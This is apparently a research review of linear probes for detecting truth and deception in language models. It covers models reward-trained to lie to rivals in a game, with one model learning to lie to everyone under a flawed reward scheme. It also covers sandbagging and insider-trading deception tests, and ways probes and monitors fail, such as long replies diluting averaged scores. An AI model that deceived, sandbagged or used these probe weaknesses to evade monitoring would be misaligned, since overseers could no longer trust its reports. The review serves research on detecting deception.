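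Jayabahu instructed some models to lie to rivals in the game and trained others with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. The original reward scheme gave 1 point for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 for lying to a rival, and deducted 1 for lying to an ally and 2 for telling a rival the truth. Lying to everyone still averages 0.25 points per trial under these rules, and Qwen2.5-14B learned to do that. After Jayabahu changed the scheme to give 1 point for every prescribed answer and deduct 2 for every other answer, the same model learned to lie to rivals 99.6% of the time and tell allies the truth 99.4% of the time.

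The probes are logistic regressions at the answer position, one per layer. An ally-fitted probe is trained to predict the secret bit from about 350 ally trials. A mixed-fitted probe is trained on 700 trials, about half with allies and half with rivals. Both are tested on how well they rank about 150 new rival trials.

### Why ally trials cannot settle what a probe reads

On ally trials, the truth and the prescribed answer are always the same. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement "perfect aliasing", and it makes a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe impossible to tell apart:

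1. Take n ally trials with hidden states h₁, …, hₙ, true bits t₁, …, tₙ and prescribed answers a₁, …, aₙ.
2. Fitting a probe means choosing the weights w and the constant b that minimise a loss, and the loss depends only on the hidden states and the labels.
3. Since aᵢ = tᵢ on every trial, replacing one set of labels with the other leaves the loss unchanged for every w and b.
4. The same fitting procedure therefore returns the same w and b. There is only one probe, which a researcher could call by either name.

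Collecting more ally trials wouldn't help, because the labels agree on those too.

On rival trials the labels are opposites, so aᵢ = 1 − tᵢ. AUROC compares the same pairs of trials for both labels, but every pair in the right order for one is in the wrong order for the other, and a tie counts as half for both. Therefore

AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

Suppose two rival trials with true bit 1 score 0.2 and 1.1, and two with true bit 0 score 0.9 and 1.6. Only one of the four pairs (1.1 against 0.9) is in the right order for truth, so the probe's AUROC for truth is 0.25. Its AUROC for the prescribed answer is 0.75. Jayabahu confirmed the identity in 751 combinations of experiment and layer, with a largest error of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, but this only checks the code, because the identity has to hold for any model.

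None of this determines how a particular probe will behave on rival trials. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state carries the truth and the second carries the prescribed answer, each coded as 1 or −1. Ally states are then (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and rival states are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A probe with weights (2, 1) and one with weights (1, 2) both score the ally states at 3 and −3, so they look equally good on ally trials. On rival trials, the first ranks every pair correctly by the truth, while the second ranks every pair backwards. Which probe a fitting procedure finds depends on how strongly the model represents each quantity, which has to be measured.

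Another ambiguity matters more for whether probes read a commitment. If a model never makes a mistake, its answer matches the prescribed answer on every trial, so a probe that seems to track the instructions may be tracking the model's own choice. Trials on which the model errs could separate the two, but Jayabahu does not report how the ally-fitted probe ranks those trials against each label.

### A score of 0.006 with the truth still present

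The clearest case is Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, after reward training on the game. It lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. The table compares it with some of the other models at the last layer.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-fitted probe | Mixed-fitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained (average of three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
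| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, reward-trained, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The mixed-fitted probe ranks the same hidden states perfectly, so the ally-fitted score of 0.006 does not show that reward training taught Gemma to hide or discard the truth. Below-chance scores also occur in more realistic tests. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.374 for a standard deception probe on a set of lies told under pressure. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing explains that result.

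The ally-fitted probe fails only in the later layers. In the Gemma run that Jayabahu describes in most detail, its score reaches 1.000 in earlier layers, then falls to 0.354 at layer 26 of 42, 0.008 at layer 27 and 0.000 from layer 29 onwards. The Yes/No probes of Jang and colleagues similarly handled reversed questions well halfway through the model and badly near the end.

Jayabahu has two pieces of evidence that the probe isn't just reading the output token in those last layers. In a simpler version of the game, where models answer with the digit itself, removing the unembedding direction that separates "0" from "1" and then refitting the probe changed its score by at most 0.001 in the two cases reported. In the Mistral model from the table, a mixed-fitted probe identified the prescribed letter with an AUROC of 0.975 at the last layer, while another probe still identified the true bit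 perfectly there, so the late hidden state contains more than the letter. Neither result rules out that the ally-fitted probe reads a more abstract plan to answer "0" or "1".

### Truth as an exclusive-or

The mixed-fitted probe can't be getting its result from the prescribed answer and the user's role alone, at least if it really fits the labels for both roles. Let r be 0 for an ally and 1 for a rival:

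| Role r | Prescribed answer a | Truth t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ally) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (ally) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (rival) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (rival) | 1 | 0 |

The truth t is 1 when exactly one of a and r is 1, which makes it the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two. Suppose a linear probe's score, αa + βr + c, is positive when t = 1 and negative when t = 0. The second and third rows then require α + c > 0 and β + c > 0, which add up to α + β + 2c > 0. The first and last rows require c < 0 and α + β + c < 0, which add up to α + β + 2c < 0. These two sums contradict each other, so no choice of α, β and c works.

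The test uses only rival trials, so flipping the sign of the ally-fitted Gemma probe would raise its score there from 0.006 to 0.994, even though it would then rank ally trials backwards. If mixed fitting had only flipped the sign, the ally-fitted and mixed-fitted probes would point in opposite directions, with a cosine near −1. In the last layer of four reward-trained models, the cosine was between 0.53 and 0.59, so the mixed fit had found a different direction. Jayabahu did not keep the mixed-fitted probe's scores on new ally trials, so there is no direct confirmation that this direction ranks trials correctly in both roles.

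The hidden state must then hold something that a linear probe can turn into the true bit. It might be the bit itself, carried forward from the prompt, but a network can also compute an XOR and make it linearly readable. *Compressed Computation* (2025) found an example in a toy network, although reading the XOR of two features took larger weights than reading one of them. Ordinary penalties on large weights should therefore favour a single feature over an XOR.

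That helps to explain why, in the game, the ally-fitted probe reads the truth in the model's early layers. The prescribed answer is more complicated than the truth because it is the XOR of truth and role. In the later layers of a model that has learned to lie, the probe reads the prescribed answer instead. By then the model has probably worked out its answer and represents it strongly because it is about to write it.

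### Models whose probes do not invert

The last two models in the main table, Llama and Mistral, have not learned to play the game. Splitting the rival trials by the true bit shows that Llama tells every rival the bit is 1, while Mistral always says it is 0. Each answer is false on about half the trials, so both models appear to lie about half the time. A check for models that always write the same letter misses this because the code keeps changing, so Jayabahu recommends reporting deception rates separately for each value of the bit.

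These models show that the labels alone don't make an ally-fitted probe invert. The prescribed answer is the opposite of the truth on every rival trial, but the probes score 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. A probe that read only the prescribed answer would score 0, and one that read only the model's actual answer, which is the same on every rival trial, would score about 0.5. So the probes must be reading the true bit to a considerable extent. Perhaps these models never learned to compute its opposite, which left little else for the probes to read. The Llama model whose probe scored 0.056 started from the same weights and trained on the same task, but with a different step size and batch size.

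How often a model lies does not by itself predict whether its probe inverts. Gemma's probe inverted even though the instructed model lied to only 79.7% of rivals. In the digit version of the game, an instructed Mistral model lied to every rival and its probe still scored 0.970, but that model told allies the truth only 53% of the time. Inversion was consistent only among models that reliably did both parts of the task. Whenever a model told allies the truth at least 98% of the time and lied to rivals at least 99% of the time, its ally-fitted probe scored 0.056 or less.

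The ally-fitted probe's score can fall abruptly within a single training run. Jayabahu followed Llama-3.1-8B through three runs and found that the probe still scored 1.000 when the model was lying to 90% of rivals. In one run, the score fell from 0.828 at a deception rate of 95.9% to 0.372 at 96.4%, and then to 0. Regular tests during training would have shown perfect scores for most of the time the model was learning to lie.

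Jayabahu also initially found an apparent difference between trained and instructed deception. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.000 after reward training and at least 0.985 under instructions. But the instructed model was worse at the game, lying to only 73.5% of rivals. In eight comparisons with Gemma and Qwen models where both versions played perfectly, the probe scored 0.000 for both. The difference in Llama could therefore have come from how well each version followed the rule.

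### Frozen and refitted probes can disagree on the same trials

Researchers often fit a new probe for each prompt or model version and compare the scores. This is risky when the truth and the prescribed answer are perfectly aliased, because each probe can learn a different mixture of the two. Jayabahu tested this by giving the same Llama-3.1-8B model fifteen versions of the instruction to lie in the digit version of the game. The versions ranged from asking the model to consider whether revealing the value was wise to demanding that it lie to rivals without exception.

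A probe fitted on ally trials from one reference version and then frozen scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials from the other fourteen versions. Probes refitted on each version's ally trials scored between 0.080 and 1.000. The gap was largest under the strictest instruction, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Both classified new ally trials from that version perfectly, so ordinary validation gave no reason to prefer either. They behaved like the probes with weights (1, 2) and (2, 1) in the example above.

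Two instructions that produced almost the same rate of lying (80.3% and 80.5%) gave refitted scores of 0.998 and 0.080. Across twelve pairs of instructions with similar lying rates, the median difference between refitted scores was 0.335. With the frozen probe, it was 0.025 over the ten pairs that could be compared. Without the frozen probe, it would be easy to mistake the 0.080 for evidence that a strict instruction reverses the model's representation of truth.

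The wording did change the hidden states. From layer 16 onwards, every alternative instruction moved the states on rival trials further from the reference than it moved those on ally trials, but the frozen probe was less sensitive to that change. The fitting method could also matter, as it did for transfer between letter codes in the experiments by Jang and colleagues, but Jayabahu used only logistic regression with C = 1. Work on other deception probes also suggests that fitting matters. When Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and scored them on fixed data, the pair of prompts used for fitting explained 70.6% of the variation in performance.

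Freezing a probe has its own problems, because the model's representation may change during training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on a coding task. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. Refitting therefore removed about half of the drop.

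*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that model updates can also shift a frozen probe's false-alarm rate while hardly changing how it ranks inputs. In nine tests of one small neural-network probe, AUROC changed by at most 0.008, but the threshold had to be reset to bring the false-alarm rate within a factor of two of the target in all nine.

Reporting both the frozen and the refitted probe scores is more informative than reporting only one. If only the frozen score falls, the information is probably still present in a different form. If only the refitted score falls, as with the strict instruction, the new probe may measure a different quantity.

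### More data and a copied bit

The mixed-fitted probe is trained on both roles, but it also has about twice as many training examples as the ally-fitted probe, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The extra data seems unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, because more ally trials would contain the same ambiguity. But a larger sample could still change the direction the ally-fitted probe learns, so the size of the gap may not be due only to separating the labels.

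The remedy also needs rival trials where the true bit is known. Someone monitoring a model for deception may have no confirmed examples of it lying, and without them there is no way in the game to fit an unambiguous truth probe.

A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the bit. The mixed-fitted Gemma probe reaches 1.000 by layer 4, which suggests it may be reading a copy of the input. Jayabahu therefore built a second game in which the model must infer the bit. For example, if queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the rule is that the overflow bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q, then the bit is 0. Other trials swap the quantities or use "more than", so the bit depends on both the order of the numbers and the direction of the rule.

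In an instructed Gemma model, the mixed-fitted probe is at chance through layer 16 and reaches an AUROC of 1.000 by layer 24. The bit is again an XOR, this time of which queue is larger and which way the rule runs. Separate probes identify these two inputs with an AUROC of 1.000 at layers 8 and 16, before the bit itself is readable. This is fairly good evidence that the model computes the bit and that the probe isn't combining the inputs itself.

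Jayabahu also fitted a probe only on trials with the "more than" rule, where the bit is which quantity is larger. It reached 1.000 at layer 8, but when the rule was "fewer than", the frozen probe scored 0.000 at layers 16 and 20 because it had learned to detect which quantity was larger. The probe fitted on both rules generalized better. Trained on two of the game's four scenarios, it scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on the other two from layer 28 onwards.

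No model lied reliably in the inferred version. In one run, the instructed Gemma model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials and gave allies the right answer on 73.3% of theirs. For an instructed Qwen2.5-14B model, the figures were 63.9% and 86.3%. Their ally-fitted probes fell below chance, to 0.374 and 0.285 at layer 40, but stayed far above the 0.006 of the original game. Three attempts to teach the inferred game through rewards failed. The mixed-fitted direction from the stated game also transferred poorly. When frozen and applied to the inferred game in the reward-trained Gemma model, it fell as low as 0.282, although a refitted probe reached 1.000.

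### Evidence from models that need knowledge to answer

An older experiment comes closer to the missing case. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned eight open models on each of twelve datasets to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, the models were trained to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high when the prompt contained "Bob". Many of the questions required arithmetic or remembered facts, so the model could not copy the truth from the prompt.

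Like an ally-fitted probe, a probe fitted on Alice's prompts could be tracking either the correct answer or the model's output, since the two agree there. On Bob's prompts, middle-layer probes usually followed the correct answer, while later ones sometimes followed the output. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. Mallen and colleagues also fitted final-layer probes on Bob's prompts with the correct answers as labels, and these reached an AUROC of about 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice. Models trained to give wrong answers therefore still carried information about the correct answers, even when they had to work those answers out. However, these models learned their mistakes from examples, not from rewards for deception.

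When the Alice and Bob labels differ, a probe can draw on knowledge that the model has. A model that is honestly mistaken may not represent the truth at all, in which case separating the labels cannot help a probe find it. Lu's truth-trained probes followed the model's opinion. Lu also tried to separate truth from opinion, much as mixed fitting does, by averaging the difference between right and wrong answers within the groups that the model endorsed and rejected. On cases where truth and opinion conflicted, the resulting direction still tended to rank wrong answers above right ones, with AUROCs for correctness of 0.167 to 0.441 across the eight comparisons.

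Jayabahu tested whether the model uses the truth that a probe finds by steering the reward-trained Gemma model with the mixed-fitted direction at layer 32. Steering at strengths up to 1.35 times the typical length of a hidden state turned at most 2 of 1,000 lies into truthful answers. In the instructed model, the ally-fitted direction had a larger effect than the mixed-fitted direction. On rival trials where the bit was 1, the share of truthful answers ranged from 16% to 93% with the ally-fitted direction, compared with 37% to 52% with the mixed-fitted direction. Even the larger effect may be only a push towards answering "1", since positive steering with either direction produced no truthful answers when the bit was 0.

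## Truth probes on negated statements and longer conversations

Jayabahu's models always had to reply, so a probe could pick up the answer they were preparing. Older research avoids this by fitting probes while the model reads plain statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", which involve no question and so no answer token. These truth probes still go wrong when the wording changes or a conversation continues, so answer tokens can't be the only thing a probe picks up instead of a judgment.

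### Two directions for true and false

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, collected simple true and false statements about where cities are, what Spanish words mean and which of two numbers is larger. They also made opposite versions by inserting "not" or replacing "larger" with "smaller". They read the hidden states of Llama-2 models at each statement's full stop because, in an earlier test, copying the state there from a true statement into a run on a false one pushed the model towards labelling the false one "TRUE".

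True and false statements separated clearly within each set, but not always along the same direction. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction separating true from false "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, while in the 70-billion-parameter model the two sets shared a direction. For statements about cities and their negations, the 13-billion-parameter model's two directions were opposite in early layers, roughly perpendicular at layer 12 and aligned in later layers.

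Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model may represent close association as well as truth. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both link two closely associated things, but only the first is true. Association therefore agrees with truth on plain statements and disagrees with it on negated ones. Similarly, the prescribed answer in the perfectly aliased game agrees with the truth for allies and disagrees with it for rivals.

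Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into a two-part account. One direction, t_G, separates true from false whether or not the statement contains "not". The other, t_P, depends on polarity, meaning that it separates affirmative statements one way and negated statements the opposite way. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives a simple way to calculate both from class averages:

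- t_A = average true affirmative state − average false affirmative state
- t_N = average true negated state − average false negated state
- t_G is proportional to t_A + t_N
- t_P is proportional to t_A − t_N

Suppose the two directions are perpendicular, with strengths g and p. Then t_A = (g, p) and t_N = (g, −p). A class-mean probe fitted only to affirmative statements has w = t_A, so on negated statements the average true score exceeds the average false score by

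w · t_N = g² − p²

If g = 1 and p = 2, the difference is −3, and the probe tends to rank true negated statements below false ones. If g and p are equal, the probe is no better than guessing. Fitting the probe on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements gives w = (g, 0), because the polarity parts cancel.

Bürger and colleagues built a classifier from the two directions. It detected a model's lies in 52 role-play scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. However, in an online discussion of their paper, *Truth is Universal*, Bürger conceded that the general direction might be a combination of other features.

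The balance between g and p also changes across the layers of a single model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured both directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 0.38 of the variance related to truth and the general direction only about 0.1. Probes fitted to affirmative city statements in layers 4 to 10 almost always scored false negated statements above true ones (AUROC near 0). At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, the two directions explained about 0.33 each. In the middle layers the general direction dominated and the probes transferred well, so Poulis and colleagues regard the two-dimensional picture as a transitional stage.

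This is nearly the reverse of the pattern for Jang and colleagues' Yes/No probes, which worked on reversed questions halfway through the model's layers but failed near the end. The early failure is probably because the model has not yet combined "not" with the rest of the sentence, and the late one because it is preparing a reply. For simple facts, a middle layer therefore looks like the safest one to probe.

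### What the wording alone predicts

Some of these transfers are weaker evidence that the probes detect truth than they seem. Garg trained classifiers on short sequences of words and letters in the statements, without using a language model, and applied them unchanged to other sets of statements. The table compares their accuracy with that of Marks and Tegmark's class-mean probes. Chance accuracy is 0.5.

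| Training set | Test set | Wording only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than and smaller than | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The wording classifier gets every "smaller than" statement wrong because it predicts the label from the number words, and their relation to the label reverses. A statement that begins "ninety-one is larger than" is usually true, while one that begins "ninety-one is smaller than" is usually false. The same kind of classifier was 99% accurate on new "larger than" statements, so a probe's success within that set proves little. The 13B probe's score of 0.07 is about what a probe would get if it tracked whether the first number is larger, either from the words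 or from a real comparison. The 70B probe does much better but is still close to guessing, even though the two sets appeared to share a direction in that model.

On negated cities, the wording classifier falls below chance because it memorised some pairs of cities and countries, and their labels flip when "not" appears. A linear classifier on the same features scored 0.47. The probe results are harder to explain. The larger model's probe does much worse than the smaller model's, although Marks and Tegmark found that probes on larger models transferred better on average.

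The last two rows are better evidence that the models represent something about truth, because wording alone does not help a probe there. But a probe for plausible text might still do well on the Spanish translations, where truth has a correlation of 0.95 with the probability that the 70B model assigns to the text. On negated translations the correlation is −0.89, so such a probe should fail badly, which makes the 0.99 there the most convincing result in the table.

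Marks and Tegmark also tested whether their directions influence the model's true/false labels, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels a false statement "TRUE" as confidently as it does a true one. In the 13B model, the class-mean direction from cities and negated cities scored 0.85, and logistic regression on the same data scored 0.33. But a class-mean direction fitted to likely and unlikely text with no factual content scored 0.70, so a direction can evidently change the label without being a good measure of truth.

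### Harder statements and added instructions

Poulis and colleagues also varied how many steps it takes to decide whether a statement is true. Their probe for single facts about cities transferred well to statements that combine two facts, but much less well to statements about how many of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on this five-city task scored 0.82 on it, while one trained on a two-city version scored only 0.57 on the five-city task, probably because a model can check each of two facts without counting. Similarly, a probe trained on two-operation sums scored below 0.65 on three-operation sums.

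These failures could mean that the truth direction changes with the task, or that the model has not reached a judgment by the end of the statement. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer the questions. A probe fitted to the counting task works fairly well, so the model's activations hold some readable information there. They may hold little for three-operation sums, since even a probe fitted to that task scored only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the sum was correct. The harder statements were also longer, which could explain part of the decline.

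Asking "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one for the statement alone. Changing the final punctuation did not explain this. However, the question calls for a reply, so the new direction may include the model's upcoming answer as well as its judgment of whether the statement is true.

A chat format can have a similar effect even when the prompt doesn't ask whether a statement is true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a probe fitted to plain text was tested on the same kind of statement in a chat template. It performed at chance in layers 24 to 30 of a Llama model but still worked in deeper layers.

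### Small talk after a lie

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, tested this kind of transfer more systematically. They turned 5,202 true and false statements on six topics into short conversations, in three formats that end with the assistant's true or false claim. They also made longer versions in which small talk follows the claim. They wrote all the replies in advance, so a "lie" is a falsehood that the model reads, whether or not the model would have said it.

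Ichmoukhamedov and Martens used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. They took the hidden state at the last token of each conversation and tested each linear probe on a topic left out of its training. They also subtracted the average state for each format and topic, so the results concern the probe's direction, and a working monitor would need another way to set its threshold.

Probes fitted to plain statements transferred well to conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly to conversations that continued with small talk after it. Fitting the probes to short conversations instead did not solve the problem, and Bürger and colleagues' method had a similar problem.

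Later tokens can't change the hidden states at the lie, so a fixed probe reading there would give the same score whether or not small talk follows. The result therefore doesn't show that the model lost the information about the lie. The last token of the longer conversation belongs to a pleasantry, and at that point the truth of an earlier claim may matter little to the model's computation, or may be encoded in a form that the probe doesn't detect.

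Ichmoukhamedov and Martens recovered much of the loss by ending every conversation, in training and testing, with a fixed question to the model about whether the conversation contains a lie. A control instruction to count letters helped less than this question but more than adding nothing, and they attribute this smaller gain to standardising the prompts.

So part of the repair has nothing to do with truth, because a fixed ending means the probe always reads after the same words, which makes the hidden states from short and long conversations more alike. The additional gain from asking about lies is harder to interpret. The question may bring back a judgment the model made earlier, or prompt the model to make one for the first time. It also turns the last token into an answer position, so the probe may be picking up the reply the model is about to give.

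Reversing the closing question to ask whether the conversation is free of lies would help separate these explanations, as would removing an expression subspace estimated from such reversals. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens did neither, so it remains unclear whether the model's judgment is restored. For only checking a claim whose position is known, applying the probe at the end of that claim is simpler than adding a phrase.

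### Conversation before the claim

Earlier text, however, can change the hidden states at the claim itself. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a factuality probe to Gemma 3 27B's hidden states as it processed "Yes" or "No" after a question. Some of the training examples had no earlier context. Others followed an announcement that it was "opposite day" and that the model should answer everything wrongly. A probe that only followed the model's usual behaviour would not have fitted both.

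Lampinen and colleagues then replayed conversations in which a model discusses its own consciousness or preaches about the power of chakras. The probe still separated right from wrong answers to general questions, but it reversed the two on questions about the conversation's topic. The model's own accuracy also fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras, while it was still 95% on general questions.

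The probe may therefore have followed what the model would say in its current role. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings switched back and forth with the side the model was taking. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think role-play is a better explanation than a lasting change in what the model believes.

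### What counts as a lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical behaviour. A probe trained on any one kind transferred well to the others, but the probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying.

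One was sycophantic lying, in which the model first answered a science question and later saw it again from a user who claimed expertise and preferred another answer. Ying and colleagues labelled the second reply a lie if the model switched to the user's answer, and honest if it kept its own. A model that was persuaded by the user therefore gets the same label as one that knew the user's answer was wrong, so a truth probe that disagrees with the label has not necessarily missed a lie. Training models for chat may also matter, since probes trained on the truth types other than ethics scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version.

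In the other kind, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and Ying and colleagues count *true* statements as lies because they violate what the user expects. A probe trained on these inverted labels scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth, so it had learned a good deal about truth, but in reverse. A perfect detector of literal truth would score 0 on the inverted labels because it would rank every true statement as honest. The ordinary truth probes did not score 0, which suggests that the prompt changed the hidden states as well as the labels.

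A probe trained on all the sets together did well on each of them, and Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist even when training on a single set fails to find them. This seems right, but a direction that fits all the sets cannot be tracking literal truth alone, because a true statement is labeled honest in most sets and a lie in the inverted one.

Comparing the angles between directions doesn't settle how many there are. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary cosine between two probes predicted transfer only moderately (R² = 0.56). A version weighted by the covariance Σ of the test data predicted it almost perfectly (R² = 0.98):

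w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the close fit is not very surprising. It does mean that two nearly perpendicular probes can rank statements in much the same order if they differ mainly in directions along which the data hardly vary.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), including Bürger, tested compliance with instructions, another feature that usually accompanies truth. In one example, the model is told to put its answer to a sum in square brackets, but the right answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. A probe trained on affirmative and negated statements scored 0.070 on such examples, ranking the wrong but compliant answer higher almost every time. Balancing the training data for negation had not separated truth from compliance.

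They then trained a new probe on chat-formatted data that included questions the model had been told to answer incorrectly, with each answer labelled by its factual correctness. The new probe scored 1.000 on the compliance test, but a high score was expected because its training data contained much the same conflict. They also tested it on personas absent from its training data, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, placing true and false answers after the same persona prompt. It scored 0.976, compared with 0.607 for the original probe and 0.885 for a version of the original adapted to chat. Most of the improvement on personas therefore came with the chat format.

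All of these tests used a single exchange. Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day examples similarly separate truth from compliance, but their probe still reversed over a longer conversation.

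## Deception probes on free text, multiple choice and follow-up questions

Unlike a truth probe, which classifies statements, a deception probe should detect whether the speaker is being deceptive. The best-known one comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). They trained it on short factual statements and tested it on longer replies in which a model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety test (sandbagging).

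### Training on honest and dishonest instructions

The recipe, which Natarajan and colleagues also use, needs no examples of real deception:

1. Take a simple fact and write it in as the model's reply, so that the model does not choose the words.
2. Before the reply, instruct the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one.
3. Drop the last five tokens of the reply. "The blue whale is the" remains, but not the ending that makes the statement true or false.
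4. Fit a logistic regression to the hidden states of the remaining tokens, to predict which instruction the model received.

Each fact appears under both instructions, so the words of the reply cannot reveal the label. The next word still might, because a model told to deceive may be about to write "smallest". In training, the instruction to deceive also always occurs together with any intention to deceive, which is another case of perfect aliasing. A probe that only detected text about deception would do just as well on the training data, but it would also flag an honest conversation about fraud.

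Natarajan and colleagues report that the original AUROCs were above 0.96 on tests such as insider trading and sandbagging. They add that the probe sometimes flagged completely honest replies. They also cite later work in which such probes flagged fiction and role-play, perhaps because the probes separate factual from creative text.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. After they corrected it, the catch rate fell to 73.2%.

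### Averaging over the reply

The mistake concerned the step that turns many token scores into one score for the reply. With n tokens, the reply's score is the average

S = (1/n) Σ (w · hₜ + b) = w · h̄ + b

where h̄ is the average hidden state. Every token counts equally, including greetings, formatting tags and restatements of the question.

Suppose a lie takes up five tokens that score 3 each, and every other token scores −0.5. A reply containing only the lie has an average score of 3. If the same lie appears in a 50-token reply, the average is (5 × 3 − 45 × 0.5) / 50 = −0.15. With a threshold of 0, the probe flags the short reply but not the long one.

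The threshold should be the value that only 1% of harmless replies exceed. The released code used the value that 1% of all tokens in those replies exceed, which gives long replies more weight. For example, if 98 replies have 200 tokens each and score about 0 on every token, and two replies have five tokens each and score 3 and 4, the ten high-scoring tokens are only 0.05% of all tokens. The token-based threshold therefore stays near 0 and flags both short replies, twice the intended rate. To flag only one reply in a hundred, the threshold has to rise above 3, and the probe will then miss more lies. A similar effect may explain why the correction lowered the catch rate.

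A small experiment from September 2026 suggests that the choice of tokens can matter a great deal for multiple-choice replies. It reused the datasets of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues but not their exact method. Probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were trained on 287 role-play examples and tested on 912 sandbagging replies. Each reply appeared once in its original form, with reasoning and tags, and once as a fixed sentence stating only the selected answer.

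| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original reply | AUROC, fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The same change of format raised the score under one averaging rule and lowered it under the other. But this result comes from one small model and one template, and each rule had its own probe. The fixed sentence also removed the reasoning that the sandbagging labels were based on. Worse, a question's source dataset alone predicts the label with an AUROC of 0.946, so the probes may have ranked the replies for reasons unrelated to deception.

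Natarajan and colleagues found almost the opposite. Across their 2,000 probes, the choice of tokens explained only 0.6% of the variation in performance on Gemma-2-9B and 0.3% on Llama-3.3-70B. But they compared the probes on three datasets that did not include sandbagging, so they could have missed an effect specific to structured replies.

### Reading the options instead of the reply

For multiple-choice questions, a probe can work without reading the model's reply. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police method in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and checks whether the suspect responds more strongly to it. The probe reads the hidden state at the last token of each option in the prompt. Its direction is found by subtracting the average state for the wrong options from the state for the correct one,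 then averaging this difference over questions the model can answer. On a new question, the option that scores highest along this direction is taken to be the one the model recognises.

Dingeto instructed eight models to answer against what they knew. The probe still picked the correct option with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.25 for guessing. On questions the models did not know, it reached only 0.28 to 0.40. A probe that had only learned what correct options tend to look like should do well on both sets, unless the questions the models know also contain stronger clues.

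Another probe in the same work scored 0.985 by reading what the model would answer, then fell to chance on a test where the model's output conflicted with what it knew. The probe that compares options passed that test, but it is sensitive to scaling. On Gemma-3, whose hidden states contain a few very large numbers, its accuracy rose from 0.389 to 0.735 after Dingeto standardised the states.

Dingeto extends the method to free text by sampling several answers from the model and treating the distinct ones as options, so the probe never reads free text as such. This works for questions with short answers, but it is hard to see how anyone could list the options for a misleading paragraph.

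### Asking the model whether it lied

A more general way to fix the format is to ask a follow-up question and probe the model's answer. Cooney and colleagues ask "Did you lie in the last message?" and read the hidden state at the model's "Yes" or "No". They train the probe on conversations in which the model is honest, lies and confesses, or lies and denies it.

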